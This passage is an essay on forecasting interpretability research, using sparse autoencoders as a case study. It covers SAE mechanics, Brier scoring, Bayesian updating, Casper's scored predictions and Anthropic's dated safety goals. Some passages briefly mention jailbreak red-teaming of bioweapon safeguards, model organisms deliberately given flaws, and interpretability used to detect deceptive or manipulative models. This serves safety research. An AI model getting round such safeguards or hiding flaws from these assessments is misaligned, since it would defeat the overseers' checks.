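# Forecasting interpretability research: calibration lessons from sparse autoencoders

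## What sparse autoencoders are, and how to score a forecast about them

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Between 2023 and 2025, much of that research focused on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which splits a language model's internal activity into many parts that a person may be able to interpret. Many researchers expected SAEs to make models understandable, and therefore safer. They formed these hopes before rigorous comparisons were available, so the episode is useful to anyone who must estimate the chances that a similar research programme will succeed.

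### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, it computes layers of numbers, called activations, and then predicts the next token. A neuron is one position in a layer's list of numbers. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record every neuron in the network, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input. Understanding what the numbers mean is harder. The obvious approach is to work out what each neuron stands for, one at a time.

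That plan soon runs into trouble because some neurons respond to several things with no evident connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and another in a vision model that fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

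The explanation that shaped the SAE programme is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail. It assumes that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space, meaning a mix of neurons in fixed proportions. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store more concepts than it has neurons, with a little interference between them.

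Elhage and colleagues showed this by training a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were usually present together, but it stored extra ones at angles to the rest when each feature was rare. If all five directions are spread evenly around a circle, they lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, on each neighbour. A small negative bias removes that false signal, and the arrangement works as long as two features seldom occur at once.

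*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observation, from superposition, which is one explanation of it. Bricken and colleagues gave an example of polysemanticity without superposition. Their model has a single on-off neuron and four equally likely features, only one of which is present at a time, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model gets that one right and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for the first two features, the model always guesses between two, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features. The SAE programme started from a plausible but unproven premise about large models. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far their toy results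 carried over to real networks, and in October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire argued, in an essay covered by Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, that most neurons are readable already.

### How an SAE works

If concepts are directions, an SAE is a way to look for those directions. It is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. A latent is a "feature" when someone takes it to stand for a concept the model uses, but many papers call every latent a feature, which assumes that each one stands for a concept.

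The process has a fixed order. Researchers run the model on a great deal of text and save the activations from one layer. For each saved list of activations, x, the encoder multiplies by a matrix of learned weights, adds a bias and sets every negative result to zero, an operation called ReLU. Out comes the sparse code z, with one number per latent and nearly all of them zero. The decoder holds one direction, dᵢ, for each latent, and adds those directions up in the proportions that the code gives:

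$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Training then adjusts all the weights to make a loss as small as possible. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give its simplest form, averaged over the saved activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the true activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total size of the code. The constant λ sets how much reconstruction error to accept in exchange for a smaller code.

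Suppose a small autoencoder has two neurons and three latents, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and biases of zero. The activations are x = (3, 4), and the encoder weights are (1, −1) for the first latent, (−2, 1) for the second and (0.6, 0.8) for the third. The encoder computes −1, −2 and 5, and ReLU turns the two negatives into zeros, so the code is (0, 0, 5). The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction. The code (3, 4, 0) would also reconstruct x perfectly, but its entries sum to 7 instead of 5. With λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.7 for (3, 4, 0) and 0.5 for (0, 0, 5), so training pushes toward the code that uses only one latent.

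The penalty makes the code's nonzero entries smaller as well as fewer. In the same example, lowering the third latent from 5 to 4.95 raises the reconstruction error by 0.0025 but cuts the penalty by 0.005, so the loss drops a little further, to 0.4975. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) lists this shrinkage as a defect that motivated newer designs, among other reasons. One of these designs, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the largest entries.

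Real SAEs are much larger. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model of the AI company Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One drawback of size was that roughly 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning that they never fired across a sample of 10 million tokens.

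The SAE loss doesn't measure whether features are meaningful or useful, or what the model does next with its activations. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) makes the last point, noting that SAE training aims to reconstruct activations rather than to capture computation. It is hard to check how much this matters on a real model, because nobody has a list of its true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. In the more realistic version, where some features were far rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them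 among the most frequent, and the TopK design recovered 43%. These directions were scattered at random and real features may not be, so the percentages do not transfer to language models. But the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well even when most of its dictionary is wrong. Reconstruction error is a proxy metric, a convenient measure used in place of the usefulness one cares about.

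### Labels, probes and steering

Training produces numbered latents without names. To name one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly, and a person or another language model proposes a description. Templeton and colleagues showed passages from the top 20 for each latent they discussed, then had the model Claude 3 Opus rate how well roughly 1,000 activating examples fitted the proposed description. Strong activations fitted well, but they said they had picked those latents for being straightforward. Weaker activations were less specific. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent also fired weakly on other bridges and monuments.

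A stricter test is whether someone who has only the label can predict which unseen passages will activate the latent. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies one such score, on which random guessing gets 0.5, to neurons. Neurons in an ordinary model scored 0.565, and neurons in a model built to keep few of them active scored 0.866. But high scores are easier to get than they seem. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting values, and these scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis that is weakly supported by hand-picked examples and better supported if it holds up when tested on near misses, which are passages that seem to fit the concept but don't.

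A linear probe, by contrast, is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to read one property from a model's activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method: running the model on prompts that do and do not have the property, saving the activations at the last token, and fitting a logistic regression, which learns one weight per neuron and turns the weighted sum into a probability. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a version with three neurons, where averaging the activations from many texts about cats yields the direction (0.8, 0, 0.35). A new activation of (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.70 along that direction, while (0, 0.9, 0.1) scores 0.035, so the first text is probably about cats.

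Training a probe requires knowing in advance what to look for and having labelled examples of it. Training an SAE requires neither, and much of its appeal was that the dictionary might contain concepts nobody had thought to look for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the two methods as working in opposite directions, with SAEs going from the network's parts to their roles and probes going from a chosen concept to the parts that match it. It adds that probes detect correlations, so a successful probe does not establish that the model uses the property it reads. Kantamneni and colleagues combined the two methods by fitting probes to small sets of SAE latents, usually 16 or 128, chosen because their average values differed most between the two classes.

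Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding to or altering its activations while it runs. With an SAE, the researcher picks a latent, sets it to a new value and adds the difference to the original activations:

$$x' = x + \sum_i (z'_i - z_i)\, d_i$$

In the two-neuron example, doubling the third latent from 5 to 10 adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which moves the activations from (3, 4) to (6, 8). Adding this difference is safer than replacing the activations with the decoder's output, because replacement also discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, which for Claude 3 Sonnet could be as much as 35% of the variance. Steering does not require an SAE, since subtracting the average activations on one kind of text from the average on another also gives a usable direction. When a steered model behaves as intended, that shows only that the intervention works. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount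 a case in which an edit changed a model's answer by activating a pathway that had been inactive, so the success was little evidence of how the model normally reached its answer.

### The episode in dates

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published the first widely noticed result. They extracted a dictionary of 4,096 latents from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and many of the latents were far more specific than the neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had reported similar work a few weeks earlier. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, and the public could soon talk to a version of the model with its Golden Gate Bridge latent turned up, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability* recalls. Negative results followed in early 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues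 found no consistent gain from SAE probes across 113 datasets, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned to other research for the time being after disappointing tests of their own. The findings from 2026 are mixed. In February, Korznikov and colleagues reported that trained SAEs performed nearly the same as partly random ones. In October, Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed 138 studies and found that whether SAEs were judged useful depended on the task and on the method they were compared with.

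### Calibration, base rates and the Brier score

A forecast can be good even when the research disappoints. Someone who gave the SAE programme a 30% chance of transforming the field, and argued for funding it on those odds, may have been right. To judge forecasts, we need stated probabilities, a way of scoring them, and a resolution criterion, which is a rule fixed in advance that decides whether a forecast came true.

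Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted things happen. About 70% of the claims that a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% probability come true. A natural starting point for estimating a probability is a reference class, the set of past cases treated as similar to the current one. The share of those cases that had the outcome being forecast is the base rate. If 4 of 20 comparable new methods went on to beat established ones in practical use, the base rate is 20%, and a forecaster who begins at 60% should explain why this case is different.

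The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.) Suppose that, before Kantamneni and colleagues published, a forecaster had given 80% to the claim that adding SAE probes to the standard methods would improve average results on their datasets. Adding them did not improve the average, so the forecast scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A forecast of 30% would have scored 0.09, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

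Because the error is squared, forecasters get the lowest (best) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is 30%, reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Reporting 80% for effect gives 0.3 × 0.2² + 0.7 × 0.8² = 0.46, and rounding down to zero gives 0.30.

Two forecasters can be equally well calibrated and still get different Brier scores. Suppose two of ten claims come true. Someone who gives every claim the base rate of 20% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16 on average. Someone who gives 50% to four claims, including the two that come true, and 0% to the other six is also perfectly calibrated, but gets a better score of 0.10 because those forecasts carry information about which claims are more likely to come true.

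### Updating on evidence

Forecasts should move as results arrive, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. When the ratio is 1, even evidence that looks impressive should leave the claim's probability unchanged.

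Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability to the claim that a new SAE will beat the best simple method on a stated practical task, then learns that its latents get excellent label scores. An SAE good enough to win would very likely score well, perhaps with probability 0.9. But a losing SAE might also score well, since the partly random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues scored only slightly below the trained ones, so let that probability be 0.75. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.30 and the probability from 20% to 23%. Both inputs are judgments, and another forecaster may choose others, but writing them down lets people see and debate where they disagree. Most errors come from the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is false, because people can easily imagine the evidence appearing if the claim is true and often forget to ask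 how often it would appear anyway.

Forecasters can multiply likelihood ratios only when the pieces of evidence are independent, given whether the claim is true. Good label scores and low reconstruction error from the same SAE both partly reflect the same training run, so they are not independent in this sense, and multiplying their likelihood ratios would overstate the evidence for the claim.

The SAE episode alone can't show whether any one person is a good forecaster. A calibrated forecaster who says 80% is wrong one time in five, so we can't tell from a single miss whether the cause was bad judgment or bad luck. Even twenty independent forecasts at 80% should produce 16 successes on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.8, so a record of 13 would be some evidence of overconfidence but not proof. Separate predictions about SAEs for probing, steering and removing dangerous knowledge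 don't make up a long record either, because they tend to succeed or fail together. But one episode can reveal a habit of reasoning that would produce repeated errors. Templeton and colleagues wrote that their training loss was "only a proxy for what we actually care about". A reader who raised the odds of a working safety tool each time that loss fell was making a mistake whatever happened afterwards, because larger dictionaries would have lowered the loss whether or not such a tool was going to work.

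## Wording a research hope so that it can be scored

A Brier score requires an outcome, and most of the hopes that researchers expressed for SAEs in 2023 and 2024 came with no agreed way to judge whether they had come true. Researchers often hedged these hopes carefully, but hedging a claim doesn't specify what evidence would settle it, so anyone judging the hopes today must first decide what the researchers meant.

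### Four statements from 2023 and 2024

The most ambitious hope predates the SAE results. In May 2023, Chris Olah of Anthropic described in *Interpretability Dreams* a research direction he called a "north star" for his team. People would like to know that a model will never lie to them or manipulate them. Machine learning tests normally measure average behavior on a sample of inputs, so they can't establish this for every input, especially those unlike anything in the sample. Olah suggested that if researchers had a complete set of a model's features, they might be able to check each one and so cover "all model behavior" in some sense. Researchers came to call this goal enumerative safety. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative, and said the direction had a significant chance of not working.

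Olah didn't explain how researchers would know that a set of features was complete, and later work at Anthropic made the problem look harder. In the January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, his team reported that it kept finding interpretable features without clear evidence that they were the "true features" or that it had found them all. In small networks that classify handwritten digits, the team didn't find the "elbow" it had hoped for, a point past which a larger dictionary would stop reducing the reconstruction error by much. In the July issue, Olah discussed an SAE with 13 million features, some of them for San Francisco neighbourhoods. Claude can also discuss small coffee shops and street intersections there, presumably at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood. He inferred that the model has at least 100 times as many features as the SAE, many of them perhaps too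 rare to extract. *Domain specific SAEs* quotes a rule of thumb from Templeton and colleagues that an SAE is likely to need about a billion live latents to find a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

Even a complete list of a model's features would need a rule for interpreting it. A model that can follow a crime novel presumably has some way to represent lying, so finding a feature for lying would not show that the model lies. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that anyone who expects a large enough list to fully describe a model is assuming that interpretable features make up its entire computation.

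The best-known remark dates from October 2023, when Anthropic announced the results of Bricken and colleagues and wrote that "the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models is engineering rather than science". The remark can be called correct if "interpreting" means extracting readable latents, since seven months later the company had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet. It can also be called wrong, if the word means knowing how a model reaches its answers, because in July 2024 Olah listed five further hurdles, several of them relatively unexplored, and gave no dates or tests for clearing them. In the October announcement Anthropic also hoped that the work would "eventually" let it monitor and steer models from the inside, but without a deadline that hope can't be refuted however much time passes.

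Templeton and colleagues opened their May 2024 paper by recalling a worry that SAEs might not scale to the best models and would therefore "be unable to practically contribute to AI safety". Whether SAEs scale could be checked, and they reported the result, but they set no task that would measure a practical contribution. A method can scale well and still be useless, though it is easy to mistake evidence that it scales for evidence that it is useful.

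On the day that paper appeared, *The New York Times* quoted Olah as saying of the challenges ahead that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". He didn't define the goal, and others had already supplied their own. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had written in a policy memo that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. The safety researcher Stephen Casper thought that how Anthropic presented its results had contributed to that error. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda, replying to him online, blamed the firm, and Rushing pointed out that Olah had said plainly that much remained to be done. They were right that nobody could honestly read Anthropic's caveats and conclude that the problem was "resolved". Still, a published test that SAEs had yet to pass would have been quicker to cite against the memo than a collection of caveats.

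### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, Casper also published probabilities for ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might contain. The paper came out sixteen days later, and he scored his predictions in *EIS XIII* (2024). Researchers in this field rarely publish probabilities and then score them. The items are simplified below, and their full wording is on the page for Manifold's prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

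| Item | Probability | In the paper? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People judge by eye whether latents look coherent | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| 2. Turning hand-picked latents up or down to test what they do | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| 3. A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| 4. Fine-tuning a model through its SAE, and beating cheap standard methods | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
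| 5. Showing that a model running through its SAE loses abilities absent from the SAE's training data | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| 6. Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in that data | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| 7. Finding and fixing a new flaw that was not in that data | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| 8. Detecting anomalies, such as attempts to bypass safeguards, by their high reconstruction error | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
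| 9. Training a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE latents | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| 10. Making arbitrary edits, chosen without looking at the latents first | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

The squared errors add up to 0.2226, so Casper's Brier score is about 0.022. Someone who gave every item 50% would have scored 0.25. A forecaster who believes a probability p expects a squared error of p(1 − p), which averages 0.104 over the ten items, so Casper also did better than his own probabilities implied. If the items were independent, those probabilities implied about a one in four chance that all three likely items would happen and none of the seven unlikely ones would. He may have been a little too cautious, or a little lucky. The list was also easier to forecast than it looks, because interpretability researchers had already done items 1 to 3 elsewhere, as Casper said when he made the forecast.

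Casper then scored the paper, adding 1 − p points for each item it contained and subtracting p points for each item it didn't, for a total of −0.74. This is the number of items in the paper, three, minus the 3.74 expected from his probabilities. He concluded that the paper had underperformed. But if the items were independent, the count would have a standard deviation of about 1.0 even if his probabilities were perfectly calibrated, so a shortfall of 0.74 is weak evidence of underperformance.

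The result also depends on a single judgment that Casper made himself. The heading of item 6 mentions finding and fixing a harmful behaviour. Casper added only in his commentary that the fix would have to compete with some way of screening the training data, and he treated that requirement as part of the item when he scored it. Zack M. Davis asked whether the paper's steering examples weren't already a practical task. Casper replied that he had counted them under item 3 but not under items 6 or 10, because the researchers had neither started from a predetermined set of edits nor compared theirs with any other editing method. That standard is sensible, but a more generous judge who read only the heading might have marked item 6 as a yes. Casper's Brier score would then have been 0.072, which is still good, but the paper's score would have risen from −0.74 to +0.26, meaning that it exceeded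 expectations under the same forecast.

Chris Leong disputed the choice of tests. He argued that learning whether SAEs work on larger models was important in itself, and that outsiders could run some of Casper's experiments but not the scaling one, which required access to a model like Claude. None of the ten items gave credit for scaling. This doesn't affect how accurate Casper was, but it weakens his complaint about the paper, because any team that spent its time on something else would score poorly on a list of mostly practical applications. The contents of one paper also depend on what a team decides to try and how it divides its results between publications, neither of which has much to do with whether SAEs are useful.

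The Manifold market solved part of this problem by covering a period instead of a single paper. Its creator asked whether researchers anywhere would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten items within about a year, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. He presumed they hadn't, left a few days for anyone to argue otherwise, and resolved the market as NO in June 2025. Since he counted the first three items as already done, a YES needed five of the remaining seven. Achieving four would have been a major success for SAEs, but the market would still have resolved NO.

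### The parts of a scorable claim

A claim about a research method can be scored when two people who disagree about the method would agree, given the same results, on whether the claim came true. To meet this standard, the claim needs to specify the method, task, comparator, threshold, set of cases, judge, date and probability.

The question should specify what counts as part of the method. Otherwise, if a probe fitted to SAE latents wins, people might disagree about whether to credit the SAE or the probe. The task should be a downstream task, meaning one that people can state and score without mentioning interpretability. When Karvonen, Rager and colleagues introduced SAEBench, a suite of eight metrics for SAEs, they observed that most earlier work had measured progress by proxy metrics of unclear practical relevance. Forecasters can make the same mistake even with a precise question. Manifold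 users could bet on *Do Anthropic's training updates make SAE features as interpretable?*, but the answer would not have shown whether the features were useful.

A test named in a forecast may turn out to be broken. David Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, later audited it. He rescored the same SAE with different random seeds, compared scores with the known quality of artificial SAEs, and checked whether scores could distinguish SAEs from different stages of training. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, he reports that two of the metrics failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings, and he advises against using them to evaluate SAEs at all. A forecaster whose claim relied on either metric would have been partly predicting noise. To prepare for this, a forecaster can write down beforehand what happens to the claim if its test fails an audit.

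The comparator is the method the new one has to beat, and the set of cases is where it has to do so. Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind compared SAEs with ordinary steering vectors on the language model GPT-2 XL. For anger, a single SAE latent steered the model better than the existing vector, but for weddings, the SAE's reconstruction of the vector steered it slightly worse than the original. Someone who chose the case after seeing the results could report either one as the finding.

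Thresholds do more work than people expect. Suppose an SAE-based method has a 20% chance of winning on each of ten tasks, independently. The chance that it wins at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The chance that it wins at least six is 0.6%. "SAEs will beat other methods on a real safety task" and "SAEs will beat other methods on most safety tasks" can pass for the same hope in conversation, yet one of them is nearly certain here and the other nearly impossible. (Real tasks are not independent, which narrows the gap. If SAEs always won all ten or lost all ten, both chances would be 20%.)

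Someone also has to judge whether the forecast came true. The creator of Manifold's *Is superposition true?* planned to settle the question by a poll, with researchers' frequent and successful use of the superposition assumption as one indication of a YES. A poll measures what voters believe, and the people most likely to vote on this question are probably those who work with the assumption every day. Casper judged his own forecasts but explained his rulings, so readers could rescore them.

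In 2024, someone could have written a claim that has all the parts, such as "By the end of 2025, SAE-based methods will beat well-tuned alternatives on most of the safety tasks on a pre-named list."

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Method | Any method that uses an SAE's latents to produce its answer, including probes fitted to latents |
| Task | Safety work with a score of its own, such as detecting harmful requests or removing dangerous knowledge |
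| Comparator | The best method without an SAE, with the same data and the same effort spent on tuning |
| Threshold | A higher score on at least six of ten tasks, by more than repeated runs differ from one another |
| Set of cases | Ten tasks, with their models and datasets, on a list that nobody may change after the forecast |
| Judge | Someone with no stake in either method, working from public results |
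| Date | 31 December 2025 |
| Probability | The forecaster's number, with the day on which they gave it |

If nobody runs the comparison on three of the ten tasks, the judge can count those tasks as losses or leave them out, and the choice can change the answer. Here they count as losses, so the claim is about what researchers will have shown by the end of 2025, and a forecaster has to allow for the possibility that some comparisons are never run. Leaving those tasks out would bring the claim closer to the question of how good SAEs are, but people tend to test and publish where they expect to win, so the remaining tasks would make SAEs look better than they are.

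### Two goals from Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic now publishes dated goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) describes them as a "forcing function" that helps departments coordinate, and in it Anthropic promises to try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't carry it out. Two goals from February 2026 are worth comparing. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" in one and in the interpretability part of the other, and it reported on both on 19 October.

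Anthropic pays outsiders bounties for jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's safeguards. One of its goals was to build an internal method for red-teaming, or attacking its own system to find weaknesses, by 1 January 2027. The method had to match or exceed what all the bounty participants could collectively find against its safeguards for chemical and biological weapons. In *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic reports that it compared an automated system with human entries on eight bounty questions and three generations of its safeguards, 24 pairs in all. The system beat the best human entry in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

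This goal had flaws too. The official test, whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", was loose, and Anthropic judged the result itself. The reported comparison covers only biological weapons. The 24 pairs reuse the same eight questions, so they provide less evidence than 24 separate trials would. But Anthropic had named a comparator in advance, and a result of 10 out of 24 would have been hard to present as a success. The forecast lacks only a numerical probability for a Brier score. If "moderate confidence" meant 60%, the forecast scores 0.16, and if it meant 80%, it scores 0.04.

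The other goal, with a target date of 1 October 2026, covered several measures for keeping Claude in line with its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. In its alignment assessments, which examine a model's tendencies for signs of trouble, Anthropic would aim to use interpretability in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". This goal also had a comparator, behavioural methods, which judge a model by what it does and writes without looking inside. But it had no set of cases, no threshold for "meaningful" and no judge, and Anthropic promised only to "aim" for the result. Anthropic explained its moderate confidence by saying that applying interpretability techniques to a new model might take longer than the time available before release.

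On 19 October Anthropic retired the goal. It had kept the constitution public and up to date, and had built an automated assessment of how well models follow it. It had also tested its alignment arguments on model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a known flaw), though less extensively than it had intended. It wrote that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all recent system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, included interpretability evidence. It didn't say whether interpretability had revealed anything that behavioural methods missed. Including this evidence in every recent card shows that Anthropic uses interpretability, but the evidence could still only confirm what other tests had already found.

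Anthropic knew how to make the comparison, because it reported one for another part of the same goal. It ran a separate oversight process on a sample of its training data, found that this "surfaced nothing beyond what our existing review processes were already catching", and stopped running it routinely. A similar finding about interpretability, whether positive or negative, would have settled the matter. To get one, Anthropic could have given two groups of investigators the same model organisms, allowed only one group to use interpretability tools, and counted the flaws each group found.

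The fair way to score a retired goal is by a rule fixed when the forecast is made. Leaving retired goals out would make the record look too good, because organisations are more likely to retire goals that are in trouble. The rule in the table above counts a result that nobody has shown as a loss, so a 60% forecast on Anthropic's interpretability goal scores 0.36. This seems harsh, since the tools may well have added something that Anthropic didn't report, but the score measures what Anthropic demonstrated, not how well its tools work. Anthropic has not set a new dated goal for alignment while it considers which goals are most effective, and its separate interpretability aim for 2027 contains undefined words of the same kind.

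### Whether early targets harm exploratory research

Some researchers would answer that this precision comes too early. Olah called interpretability a "pre-paradigmatic" field, one that has yet to settle on its basic concepts, and argued that such a field gains more from people who explore and follow their own taste than from those who reason backwards from safety goals. He argued this partly because researchers can easily find what they are looking for. In a vision model, the layer just before the one that detects dog heads already has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A researcher who looks for a dog detector there with a linear probe will find one, because those parts together predict a dog's head very well, but will have misunderstood the layer. A team under pressure to hit a target would have even less reason to notice the mistake.

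A field's concepts also change. In July 2024 Olah revised his team's definition of a linear representation, partly because other researchers had found features that take up several dimensions instead of lying along one direction. A target set in 2023 for the number of one-directional features extracted would by then have measured something that mattered less. This is a good argument against early targets for a field's own theoretical quantities, but a much weaker one against targets for downstream tasks, such as catching harmful requests, because a tool's success at those doesn't depend on what a feature turns out to be.

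Public targets do change what people work on, which is what Anthropic wants from a forcing function. In May 2026 it delayed part of an exploratory security project by four and a half months so that the people involved could work on another roadmap goal. Anthropic expected the switch to make its systems safer, but an exploratory interpretability project could easily be delayed in the same way for work with a nearer deadline. The success of the red-teaming goal is only modest evidence against Olah's argument, which is about research that has no technical path yet. Anthropic called the red-teaming work a research problem whose progress might be hard to predict, but it already had a technical path in mind.

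A forecast doesn't have to be a target. Casper, an outsider, published his probabilities sixteen days before the paper, far too late to redirect the work, but we still learned from them. Exploratory researchers can also make scorable predictions without promising any application. Olah's team hoped to find an elbow in the reconstruction error and reported that there wasn't one. They could easily have written down a probability beforehand. How a funder responds to an early miss is a separate decision, because a NO is the expected result for any programme it knowingly backed as a long shot. Some researchers want to go further and use test tasks to choose their projects, but that is a policy for running a field and needs its own defence.

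The objection covers someone who says only that SAEs are worth exploring because nobody yet knows what is inside these models. If they also claim that the work will let people monitor and steer models, they have made a practical prediction, and it is fair to ask them on which tasks, compared with what, and by when.

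## Choosing comparable past cases and a starting probability

Once a claim names a task, a comparator and a date, a forecaster can put a probability on it. Forecasters usually do better if they start with a base rate and only then adjust for details such as how good the idea is, how impressive the first results look and how able the team is.

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes learning the value of comparable past cases from a textbook project. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high school course on judgment and decision making for Israel's education ministry. About a year in, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers centred on two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox thought that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others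 had taken less than seven years. His own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's, because he hadn't thought of those teams until Kahneman asked. The book took another eight years, and nobody ever used it.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky called an estimate based on a project's own details the inside view, and one based on the record of similar projects the outside view. Kahneman warns that Fox's figures were accurate by luck. He argues that the outside view, with a well-chosen class of similar projects, shows roughly where the answer lies and gives the forecaster an anchor to adjust from.

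### The reference class problem

Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues applied this idea to large construction projects, under the name reference class forecasting. A planner collects finished projects of the same type, looks at how far their costs ran over budget, and raises the new project's estimate accordingly. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles on the procedure and found that it mostly compared well with other methods. In a simulation study the review cites, a forecast that started from the reference class and was then updated using a model of the project had a smaller error than a forecast from either source alone.

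Some of the exceptions matter for research too. For public buildings in Turkey, class-based forecasts were the most accurate before design work, but statistical methods that used detailed estimates did better afterwards. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that class-based forecasting would have stopped some bad projects and some good ones, with no overall economic gain. The same could happen if funders rejected research projects because of a low base rate.

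All of this assumes that someone has already chosen the class of past cases. The philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out in a 2007 paper that we can classify a single proposition in several ways, and that its probability can change with the classification. A plan to catch harmful requests with SAEs can be classified as an interpretability method, as a basic research finding with a promised application, or, if a company sets a deadline for it, as a corporate goal. Each class has a different track record. Hájek argued that the problem affects every major interpretation of probability, including the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief.

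Choosing the narrowest class of past cases doesn't solve the problem, because a class that matched SAEs exactly would contain only SAEs. In a study of 52 projects that Cantarelli and colleagues discuss, matching on more properties made forecasts more accurate but left fewer cases to base them on. Roth and Tolbert argue in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. People who forecast research agendas rarely have many cases, so the practical approach is to try several classes and see how much the forecast changes.

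### Earlier interpretability methods

The closest comparison class is interpretability methods that came before SAEs. Here, a method counts as a success if it helped people do a practical task better than they could without it. A method whose benefit nobody has shown counts as a failure, as in the illustrative claim about SAEs.

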